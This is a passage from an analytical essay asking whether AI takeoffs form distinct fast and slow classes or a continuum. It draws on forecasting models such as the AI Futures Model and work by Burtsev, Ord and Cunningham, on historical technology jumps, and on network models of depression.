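The last column rises and falls only once, so it has one hump. A second, narrow hump could fall within a single row, but nothing suggests one. A lognormal curve with a median of 2.9 years and a log standard deviation of 1.07 comes within 10 percent of Davidson's lengths at the 10th, 20th, 80th and 90th percentiles. The invented population of 1,000 takeoffs had almost the same spread. So a researcher who fitted classes to Davidson's runs in years would probably find a fast class and a slow class, for the reason Bauer and Curran gave.

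### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed current simulation is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and published the scenario AI 2027. It divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a leading company's coding. In the second, it catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. In the third, AI improves itself without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence. AI becomes superintelligent when, at virtually every cognitive task, it is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

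How quickly the third stage goes depends largely on two opposing effects. Better AI has better research taste and so gets more from each experiment, but further improvements become harder to find. The AI Futures Project combines them in a ratio b, which compares how long each doubling of AI's boost to research takes with the doubling before it:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

β measures how quickly improvements get harder, and m is the number of times research taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. With the median values, β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the runs, b is below 1, so the doublings speed up even if only research taste is improving. In 17 percent, b is below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as the group's earlier model.

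The ratio of each doubling time to the one before, b, has a definite threshold at 1, but that need not split takeoffs into two groups by length. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 6.5 years when b is 0.9, 10 years when b is 1, and 16 years when b is 1.1, so the length changes steadily as b crosses the threshold.

The published percentages also look continuous. With forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, AI gets from automated coding to superintelligence within a year in 26 percent of runs and within three years in 43 percent. The median run takes about five years. A single lognormal curve fitted to the first two figures has a median of 4.5 years, close to the actual one. The curve is very wide, with the middle two-thirds of takeoffs lasting from 5 months to 48 years. Three figures are too few to rule out a second peak, but they give no reason to expect one.

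The earlier model, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, came closer to dividing takeoffs in two. It listed milestones between a superhuman coder and superintelligence, estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next, and then adjusted for how much AI would speed them up. It assumed that the supply of computing power would not grow during the takeoff. The AI Futures Project describes its new model as less "binary", with lower probabilities for both very fast and very slow takeoffs, and after a brief investigation it attributes this mainly to including growth in computing power. That makes sense, because if self-improvement stalls, progress nearly stops unless new chips keep arriving, in which case AI can still reach superintelligence eventually. Much of the apparent division between fast and slow takeoffs seems to have come from leaving out growth in computing power.

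In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, and very fast takeoffs became rarer still.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated a narrower event, in which AI improves its own software without extra computing power. They measured its size by how many years of progress, at recent rates, it would fit into less than one year. They gave a probability of about 60 percent to more than three years of progress and about 20 percent to more than ten, which leaves about 40 percent for less than three years and about 40 percent for three to ten. A distribution with a single broad peak would look like this, but such coarse ranges could easily hide a second peak.

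### Humps that forecasters put there

Even a clear second hump in a simulation's results would be hard to interpret. Simulated takeoffs differ because a forecaster was unsure which parameter values were correct and drew them from a range, whereas psychiatric patients actually differ from one another. The real takeoff will have only one set of values, so the spread of the runs mostly describes the forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose engineers think that a bridge will open next year if a court approves it and in ten years if the court doesn't. Their forecast for that one bridge has two humps because they don't know how the court will rule.

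Modellers' opinions also shift the whole set of simulated runs. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing one setting in the AI Futures Model, whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move that date from 2028 to 2049. These dates concern when a takeoff starts, not how long it lasts, but estimates of its length rely on the same kind of judgement. Davidson has accepted the criticism that the 2025 simulation used too narrow a range for how efficient AI software could ultimately become. A wider range would produce more of the most dramatic explosions without any new information about AI.

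Forecasters sometimes adjust the results directly. In the mid-2026 update, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that the model made long takeoffs too likely because it ignores AI's help with making chips. This forecaster gave every run a maximum length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and gave a quarter of the runs a minimum length of six months to allow for unknown delays. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they pile up runs at these four lengths, and a program looking for classes would find a distinct class at each. If someone applied the adjustments to the lognormal curve with a median of 4.5 years, about 4 percent of takeoffs would last exactly six months, 16 percent exactly two years, 12 percent exactly five years and 9 percent exactly ten years.

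The same problem affects correlations between features. Among the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35 percent have a more aggressive b than the earlier model, about twice the share among all runs. Part of this correlation comes from the equations, because some settings speed up research both before and after AI automates coding. But the AI Futures Project also specified that the settings for coding and for research taste should tend to be high or low together, so an analyst might mistake the effect of that choice for a cluster of early, fast takeoffs. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right, and suspects a later takeoff might be extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

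Researchers could separate the effect of a model's equations from the effect of the forecaster's choices by running the model with several different ranges of settings, none of which has two humps itself, and seeing whether two groups of takeoffs appear every time. They could then repeat this with models that other people built on different principles. If two groups appeared in both checks, that would be good evidence that something about self-improvement, at least as forecasters currently understand it, divides takeoffs into groups. It wouldn't show that the models are correct, and the AI Futures Project trusts its own model less about the speed of takeoff than about when takeoff will begin.

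### Jumps in technology

Historical cases, unlike simulations, don't depend on a forecaster's settings. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts investigated 38 technological trends, including the size of ships and the power of explosives, to find out how often progress jumps. Ten events met their two main criteria. The jump had to be large, equal to more than a century of earlier progress, and robust, meaning the records were good enough to establish the earlier trend.

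Grace and her colleagues warned against reading ten jumps in 38 trends as a rate, because they deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection and estimated that about 24 percent of technologies had a major discontinuity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the right figure for AI could be as low as 5 percent. Shah argued that AI has no obvious counterpart to the new physics behind nuclear weapons, that researchers have worked on it for more than sixty years and may have already made the easy discoveries, and that a jump right around human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point.

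Many of the ten events involved a feature that was impressive but not very useful by itself. In 1918 the German army shelled Paris with a gun that could send a projectile more than 40 kilometres into the air, about six times the previous record. The Paris Gun frightened people but achieved little militarily. A huge advance on one AI benchmark might similarly have little effect on the economy.

Other jumps happened when a technology first became good enough to compete. Aeroplanes had been improving for years before one crossed the Atlantic non-stop in 1919. It was far faster than any ship, so the record crossing time dropped suddenly. If the Wright brothers' first aircraft could have flown that far in 1903, it would barely have beaten the ships, and the record would have improved gradually from then on. This looks like the more worrying precedent for AI, which could improve steadily at research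 for years and then overtake human researchers as soon as it can do the whole job.

The ten events don't show that jumps are a separate kind of progress. That would require evidence that jumps of a few decades are rarer than both smaller and larger ones, and a list of events that passed a cutoff of 100 years doesn't show how many fell just below it. Grace and her colleagues also had to decide whether each trend was a straight line, like the ratings of chess programs, or an exponential, like the size of ships, and that choice affects how many years of progress a jump represents.

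### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) looks for distinct periods of growth by fitting curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. Hanson found three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew at a steady rate within each mode, and each rate was about a hundred times the previous one. If another mode follows the same pattern, world output could double within days.

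This is the closest the historical record comes to a finding of classes, but the number of modes depends on how they are assumed to combine. Fitting the data takes four exponential modes if total output is simply their sum, but three are enough if the modes can depend on one another, as industry depended on farms to feed its workers. In the three-mode version, the Industrial Revolution is also a smoother transition than the arrival of farming.

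Christiano sees no modes in the same history. He thinks growth has been accelerating for a very long time and AI will be another, faster step in that process. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reproduces a chart of British output in which the Industrial Revolution is hard to pick out from a smooth exponential curve. A few exponential curves added together can imitate a single accelerating curve, much as two bell curves can imitate a skewed one. Estimates of output before 1800 are also partly guesswork. With only two or three transitions to examine, and rough data on all but the last, I doubt anyone can tell Hanson's modes from Christiano's curve just by how well each fits the data.

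### Chimpanzees and chess engines

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about takeoff partly because they compare it with different things. Christiano's main examples are economic growth, ships, computers and chess programs, all of which improved fairly steadily. Yudkowsky points to the nuclear bomb, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin, and two DeepMind AI systems, AlphaGo (which beat the best human players of the board game Go) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins). For example, no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions existed a year before it.

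Yudkowsky's most important example is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. The second also happened quickly by evolutionary standards. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees seven million years ago, which is about the same fraction of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period as one year is of the history of AI research. The post calls the comparison forced, but on that scale a chimpanzee-level AI, too weak to double world output, would come only a year before a human-level one, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

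Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for scientists. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at technology, so natural selection left easy improvements unmade until some of our ancestors began to benefit from them. The post compares this to a company that has excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does set one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. AI companies, by contrast, work hard to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements early, and usefulness should rise more steadily.

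Yudkowsky conceded that deliberately aiming for general intelligence should change the shape of the curve. He still thought the human case showed how widely general intelligence can apply, since brains that natural selection shaped for making hand axes and outwitting other humans can also build nuclear power plants. He saw no reason to be confident that a system with most of the depth and breadth of human intelligence, but only a tenth of the practical impact, must come first.

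Christiano's reply seems stronger on this example, since it gives a specific reason why evolution would produce a jump and AI companies would not. The post reaches a similar conclusion and recommends giving the comparison little weight. But companies can work steadily only towards abilities they know how to test, so an important ability that nobody was measuring could still arrive in a jump, as human intelligence did.

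Their argument about inventions was also about how much effort a field receives. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to too few people working on Go to fill in the intermediate steps, and expected far fewer such jumps once AI attracted hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky suspected that valuable ideas can go unnoticed even in a crowded field, so one project could still find something its rivals had missed. Investment in AI has since reached the scale they were discussing, so recent AI progress is a fairer test of Christiano's explanation than AlphaGo was.

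Some of their cases may not conflict. The writer Gwern, commenting on the debate, described progress as a stack of S-shaped curves, in which each new method starts slowly, improves rapidly and then levels off. The post applies this to the technology industry, whose profits might grow smoothly while personal computers, smartphones and cryptocurrency each boom in turn. Bitcoin can then be a sudden arrival among cryptocurrencies even though the industry as a whole had an ordinary year.

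This makes it risky to put all the historical cases into one sample. Christiano's examples are mostly totals or long-running trends, in which many separate inventions average out, while Yudkowsky's are mostly single inventions. A researcher who combined them and looked for classes might well find a smooth group and a sudden one. The groups would come from how the researcher collected the cases, as in psychiatric studies that add clinic patients to a sample of the general public.

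## Thresholds in models of self-improving AI

Researchers can look for a threshold in the mechanism of takeoff using only an equation, without the many examples they would need to sort takeoffs into classes. Several recent mathematical models describe AI that speeds up AI research, and most contain a critical value at which the type of growth changes. The models are simple enough to work out whether crossing that value would also change how long a takeoff lasts.

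### Passing through r = 1

A common equation for technology that helps to improve itself is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI capability, k sets the overall pace, and r, the returns parameter, determines how the rate of progress depends on current capability. At r = 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of progress, so growth is exponential. Each doubling takes longer than the last when r is below 1, and less time when r is above 1. Growth is singular only above this threshold, where A reaches infinity at a finite date.

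To find how long a takeoff lasts, start at A = 1. A small rise dA takes dA/(kA^r) years, and adding up these intervals gives the time to an M-fold gain:

t = (M^(1−r) − 1) / (k(1 − r)), or t = (ln M)/k if r = 1

The table gives this time in years for k = 1 per year.

| r | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Trillionfold gain | Infinite gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.9 | 74 | 1,251 | Never |
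| 0.9 | 10.0 | 30 | 148 | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 14 | 28 | Never |
| 1.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5 |

The time to a thousandfold gain changes smoothly as r crosses the threshold. Raising r from 0.99 to 1.01 shortens it only from 7.2 years to 6.7. A small difference in r changes the time more when the target is higher, because it has longer to compound, but there is a break at the threshold only for an infinite gain. The time also depends on the pace k. With k = 2, a takeoff at r = 0.9 achieves a thousandfold gain in 5.0 years, the same as a takeoff at r = 1.1 with k = 1. A takeoff's duration alone therefore doesn't show which side of the threshold it was on.

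Capability still grows below the threshold. At r = 0.9, it rises a thousandfold in ten years and never levels off. Yudkowsky's description of a curve that is "either flat" or "FOOM" fits a different model much better.

### One cause and two groups

That model is the chain described earlier, in which each round produces g times as much improvement as the one before. Starting from one unit, the total is 1 + g + g² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor, whose chain reaction has the same threshold.

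After twenty rounds, the totals for g = 0.99 and g = 1.01 are similar. If the rounds continue, the first total levels off at 100 and the second grows without limit.

Suppose g is spread evenly from 0 to 2 across possible takeoffs, and physical limits cap the gain at 1,000-fold. About 45 percent of takeoffs end with less than a tenfold gain, because g is below 0.9. Another 50 percent reach the cap. Only 5 percent, those with g between 0.9 and 0.999, end in between. The continuous variation in g therefore produces a continuum of early results but two groups of final results.

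The threshold separates explosions from attempts that die out, not fast takeoffs from slow ones. As g falls, the number of rounds needed to reach the cap rises without a gap, from 10 at g = 2 to 49 at g = 1.1 and 241 at g = 1.01, so an explosion can take almost any length of time.

Even this division depends on two assumptions. One is that every explosion stops at the same level. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the available training data, and warns that an explosion might end far below the limits of intelligence itself. If the ceiling is equally likely to fall in any of the five factors of ten between 10 and 1,000,000, about 45 percent of takeoffs still end below tenfold. But 15 percent end between 10 and 100, and about 10 percent in each factor of ten after that, so the upper group spreads out into a long tail.

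The other assumption is that all progress comes from the chain. If human researchers add one fresh unit in every round, even a weak chain eventually reaches 1,000. It takes 501 rounds at g = 0.5, 109 at g = 0.9, 45 at g = 1, 27 at g = 1.1 and 13 at g = 1.5. Takeoffs then differ only in how long they take, with no break at g = 1. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's simulation gave less binary results when it included growth in computing power.

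### A reproduction number for AI research

The nearest published relative of the chain model also includes ordinary research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the number of people each patient infects. For AI research he defines it as

R = χa/σ

The gain a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction χ is the part of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. The hardness σ is how much harder the next improvement is to find. If an improvement could make research 12 percent more productive, half of this gain survives, and the next improvement is 5 percent harder to find, then R = 0.12 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 1.2. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

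Burtsev simulated the transition from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence for different values of a. The middle column below gives the highest reproduction number each run reaches, calculated from his formulas.

| Gain, a | Highest R | Years from general intelligence to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 0.45 |

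Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration, so the years aren't forecasts. In the model, even feedback too weak to cross the threshold shortens the passage by 19 years. In the run that barely crosses it, R falls below 1 again before AI reaches general intelligence, yet the passage takes 12 years instead of 72. Burtsev also shows that the rate at which small gains grow passes smoothly through zero at R = 1, so a system that has just crossed the threshold would look like one that hasn't.

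Crossing the threshold also doesn't require one project to pull ahead. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.5 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. In Burtsev's simulation, the passage took 2.8 years for three open laboratories that learn from one another and 6.1 years for three secretive ones, even though the open laboratories put in less effort. If real laboratories share their advances this readily, the kind of explosion Yudkowsky expects could happen without the local winner that Hanson doubted.

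### Faster than exponential but never infinite

The equation dA/dt = kA^r leaves no room between exponential and singular growth. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of raising A to a power. If the rate of progress is any positive function f(A), the time to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular only if this integral is finite. If f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, although the growth rate keeps rising. Starting from A = 2 and using natural logarithms, capability is about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it never becomes infinite. Ord gives a family of such functions, including A log A log(log A). Raising the last factor of any of them to a power even slightly above 1 makes growth singular.

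Ord suggests that A log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they benefit a little from one another's work. He concedes that this zone is narrow and that duplicated work, or ideas becoming harder to find, could easily push growth out of it. The zone is much wider in his next model, which accounts for how long each round lasts.

### The length of a round

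Differential equations treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a new AI before that AI can help build the next one. Suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows by A² per year. If growth is continuous, capability becomes infinite after one year. If it comes in yearly rounds, capability is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and about 3.3 million after five. This is extremely fast, but capability stays finite after any finite number of rounds.

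Ord proves a theorem about this. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round and ΔAₙ the capability gained in it. Growth is singular if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

The rounds must shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the gains must not shrink so quickly that their total levels off. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they design. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The second takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

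Ord also compares two extreme cases, both starting at A = 1. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The rounds shorten too slowly for a singularity, but A reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, reaching infinity at about year 101, but A gains only about 69 in the first fifty years. The boundary between singular and non-singular growth is mathematically exact, yet nearly everyone would call the first case the faster takeoff.

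Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies can shorten rounds indefinitely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around it, but these improve only a small part of the process. Others take months or, for new chip-making machines, decades. If rounds have a minimum length, Ord expects an explosion to have several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get shorter, growth is exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

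An example with invented numbers shows why observers might not know where they were in this sequence. Suppose each round raises capability by 20 percent, the first takes 26 weeks, and each later round is 10 percent shorter than the one before. If the rounds can keep getting shorter forever, capability becomes infinite after 260 weeks. If no round can take less than a week, growth settles at 20 percent a week and capability always stays finite. The two cases are identical for the first 250 weeks, during which capability rises 285-fold.

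Measurements over a finite period can't settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at every level of capability. Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for singular growth and an r below 1 as some evidence against it. He also recommends tracking how r changes and how far the generation time can fall, perhaps by requiring companies to report it. Near a threshold, even small measurement errors would leave the outcome uncertain.

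He also points out that a takeoff can be dangerous without any of this. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### Automating the researchers

Models of AI research often start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above zero if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below the threshold.

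In 2026, Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek used this framework to ask when automating AI research produces explosive growth. As Ord explains, they model AI that can do research as well as people. The amount of AI labour is then computing power multiplied by A, so more efficient software also adds AI researchers. A therefore appears in the equation a second time, and r becomes 1 + λ − β. Full automation takes r across the threshold if λ is larger than β.

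A simple extension covers partial automation. If a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises total research effort by f percent, where f is the share of the work that AI does, then r = 1 + λf − β, and the threshold is at f = β/λ. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, AI has to do 75 percent of the work to reach it. At 70 percent, r is 0.96 and a thousandfold gain takes 8.0 years with k = 1. At 80 percent, r is 1.04 and it takes 6.0 years. Automating the last few percent of the work before the threshold matters no more than automating the first few percent after it. But if one new model took a company from 50 percent automation to 100 percent, r would go from 0.8 to 1.2, and the time to a thousandfold gain would fall from 14.9 years to 3.7, mostly because of the sudden jump in automation rather than the threshold.

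Besides the software loop, there is a possible economic loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which in turn improve AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops using a result by Davidson and his co-authors. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and two economic loops have strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, none reaches the threshold of 1 alone, but together they total 1.1. Cunningham and his co-authors expect the larger economic loops to be slower, however, so crossing the threshold this way might not produce a short takeoff.

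### More researchers, the same chips

The models above assume that AI researchers can run as many experiments as they need. But testing an idea takes computing power, and a company can't multiply its chips as easily as its software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how much this matters. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra computing power. For instance, careful thought might let researchers choose better experiments and run fewer of them.

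If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit no matter how many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion from software alone then requires ideas to become easier to find as AI improves, to the point where human researchers could have started one without AI. They find this implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as the growing number of AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

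Here too, the threshold is exact only in the long run. The table shows how research effort changes if the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and computing power stays fixed, using Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weight on the two inputs.

| σ | Research effort multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 1.1 | 54 |
| 2 | 266 |

Research effort can never rise more than 512-fold at σ = 0.9 and has no limit at σ = 1.1, but a thousandfold increase in researchers boosts it greatly in both cases. A bottleneck with σ just below 1 would therefore do little to prevent a dramatic acceleration, whereas one with σ = 0.5 would prevent it.

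To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. If companies switch heavily towards chips when chips become cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58. When they instead measured computing power by how many experiments it would allow at the scale of the company's largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because chips became cheaper while models grew so much that each full-scale experiment became more expensive.

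Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 yearly observations, and several of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing used for training. As a result, research computing drops out of the second calculation, and the estimate depends on how the number of staff changed. Training computing also appears on both sides of that equation, which helps explain why the second model appears to fit so well. The data are compatible with both no bottleneck and a nearly total one.

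### Accelerations that fizzle out

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ. They ask whether AI progress would speed up by itself if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires three numbers whose product is more than 1:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI gets better
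- how much AI gets better when algorithms improve

Cunningham and his co-authors set the first number at 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled every year, and the third at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if one extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is 9 percent a point, so Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that AI has not crossed the threshold.

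That conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. Their paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold, which would lower the requirement to about 7 percent, so a 9 percent return would be enough. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and if the true figure is twofold, the return is only 4 percent a point. The 9 percent is also an average, and Cunningham and his co-authors think the return is rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, for example, each of the last 4 points raised it by about 19 percent.

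Cunningham and his co-authors also explain why an acceleration might not last. Suppose training an AI takes two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even making it free would only double overall efficiency. Progress would accelerate at first, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Some improvements also have low ceilings. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. They call an acceleration followed by a stall a growth spurt, and consider such spurts likely.

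An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, such as making training more efficient, without improving as quickly at messier work. The feedback loop would then pass its threshold while the rest of the economy changed little.

Growth spurts make takeoff harder to classify because a single takeoff could cross the threshold several times, accelerating after each new discovery and slowing as researchers exhausted it. Burtsev's model allows for this pattern if scientific breakthroughs keep opening up new room for improvement. But nobody knows whether any acceleration would fade. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors wrote that the evidence for each possible bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

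### Symptoms that cause each other

Some psychiatrists also use feedback to explain depression. Taxometric studies treat its symptoms as signs of a hidden condition, but in a network model the symptoms cause one another. Insomnia leads to fatigue, fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, and poor concentration may lead to low mood and self-reproach. A person with these five symptoms could be diagnosed with depression even if no underlying condition produced them all.

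Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016), in *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System*, built such a model from interviews with 8,973 twins about 14 symptoms. At each step, symptom i becomes active with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(bᵢ − Aᵢ))

where bᵢ is the symptom's threshold and Aᵢ is the total push from other active symptoms. If the threshold is 3 and two active neighbours each contribute 1, the probability is 27 percent. If each contributes 2, it is 73 percent.

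Cramer and her co-authors multiplied all the connection strengths by 0.8, 1.1 or 2 to make a weak, a medium and a strong network, and ran each for 10,000 steps, starting with no symptoms. In the published part of the record, the weak network never had more than seven active symptoms, and it recovered by itself. The medium network repeatedly developed more symptoms and then recovered. The strong network quickly entered a depressed state and stayed there, although nothing outside it had changed.

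A simplified version shows how the same system can change either gradually or abruptly. Suppose all symptoms are alike and chance fluctuations average out. The share of active symptoms, p, then settles where

p = 1/(1 + e^(b − wp))

Here w is the strength of the connections, and growing stress lowers b. If w is 2, the share of symptoms that are present rises steadily with stress. If w is 8, the share climbs to 15 percent and then jumps to 99 percent. It then stays above 85 percent until stress has fallen well below the level that caused the jump, when it drops to about 1 percent.

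This model has a natural boundary at w = 4, because the system has two stable states only when connections are stronger than that. But the jump grows continuously from zero as w rises above 4. At w = 4.1, the share jumps only from 42 to 65 percent, which could be hard to distinguish from a steep but gradual rise.

The network model could also explain why depression looks dimensional in surveys but feels like a distinct state to patients. People may differ by degrees in how strongly their symptoms are connected, while a person whose symptoms are strongly connected switches between two states. *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system* notes that patients describe their normal mood and their depression as discrete states. Repeated interviews with one patient could reveal this switching, but an AI takeoff would probably involve only one switch.

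The evidence for the model is mixed. *A Narrative Review of Network Studies in Depression* describes one study in which treatment with mindfulness or antidepressants did not weaken patients' connections. In another, patients with stronger connections improved more over the following year, although the simplest version of the theory predicts that they would stay ill. The review suggests that strong connections make a person's state unstable, so it can shift for better or worse. That is plausible, but a theory that allows both outcomes is harder to test.

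### Signals before a tipping point

Models with tipping points predict a warning sign called critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches the tipping point. For example, a bad night might affect a healthy person's mood for a day, but affect someone close to a relapse into depression for a week. As recovery slows, each day's mood resembles the previous day's more closely, and a researcher can measure that from a diary without knowing what causes the depression.

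Researchers have seen this on a small scale. One patient with a history of depression rated their mental states several times a day for almost eight months, and the ratings showed critical slowing down before a relapse. This result is encouraging, but one patient's relapse can't show how often the signal would give a false alarm. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* reanalyzed this patient's data to test whether the signal also indicates if symptoms will get worse or better, then repeated the analysis with 134 young adults who gave daily ratings for six months. Another review, *Mental disorders as networks of problems*, notes that most work on prediction has tracked emotions such as sadness and fear, not symptoms such as insomnia and fatigue.

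The same mathematics applies to self-improving AI, although nobody appears to have tested it. In the chain model, the effect of a one-off improvement is multiplied by g each round. The effect halves in one round if g is 0.5, in about seven if g is 0.9, and in 69 if g is 0.99. If the benefits of isolated discoveries lasted longer and longer, an observer could infer that the feedback was approaching its threshold.

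The signal is slowest near the threshold, when people would need it most. If a round takes three months, the effect of a discovery at g = 0.99 takes 17 years to halve. Long before then, the feedback would probably change, and other discoveries would hide the effect. Psychiatrists also look for slowing in a mood that hovers around a stable level, whereas AI capability is already rising steeply. An observer would first have to estimate what the trend would have been without the discovery.

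A more direct method is for companies to measure how much each new model speeds up the research behind the next one. Burtsev and Cunningham's group both recommend this, and Cunningham's group suggests doing it with randomised trials inside the companies. A trial would take months and could detect stronger feedback before it visibly changed the capability trend.

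## Reading a break in the capability trend

By late 2026, AI was improving faster than two years earlier, at least on tests of programming and mathematics. People who study the trend disagree about whether the pace changed on a particular date or gradually, and about how much of the change came from AI helping with AI research. A single series of measurements can help answer both questions, although no series yet covers a whole takeoff.

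### Three paths to the same score

Suppose an index of AI capability starts at 100 and rises by 15 points a year. After a year, it could jump by 15 points and then return to its old pace. Its pace could instead double to 30 points a year and stay there, which would put a kink in the line. Or the index could have followed a smooth curve all along, getting slightly steeper every month. The table uses invented numbers, and its last column shows the quadratic curve that best fits the kinked line over the first 24 months.

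| Month | Jump | Kink | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 6 | 108 | 108 | 107 |
| 12 | 130 | 115 | 116 |
| 18 | 138 | 130 | 129 |
| 24 | 145 | 145 | 146 |
| 30 | 153 | 160 | 166 |
| 36 | 160 | 175 | 190 |

After two years the three paths are within a point of each other. A year later they are spread over 30 points, which is two years of progress at the original pace.

One equation covers both kinds of break:

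y = a + bt + J·(1 if t ≥ c, otherwise 0) + K·max(t − c, 0) + error

Here y is the index, t is time, c is the date of the break, J is the size of the jump and K is the change in slope. The break is a pure jump if K is zero and a pure kink if J is zero. To fit the smooth curve, an analyst replaces the J and K terms with a single t² term.

A jump would confirm that progress can break from its trend, but one lucky discovery could cause it without any feedback. A kink suggests a lasting change in how people produce AI, like the changes in world economic growth between Hanson's modes. A kink is also a more robust finding than a curve, because a smooth change of scale can straighten a curve but can't remove a kink. If the trend is a smooth curve, recent progress differs from earlier progress only in degree, and any start date for the acceleration is a convention, like the five-symptom rule for depression.

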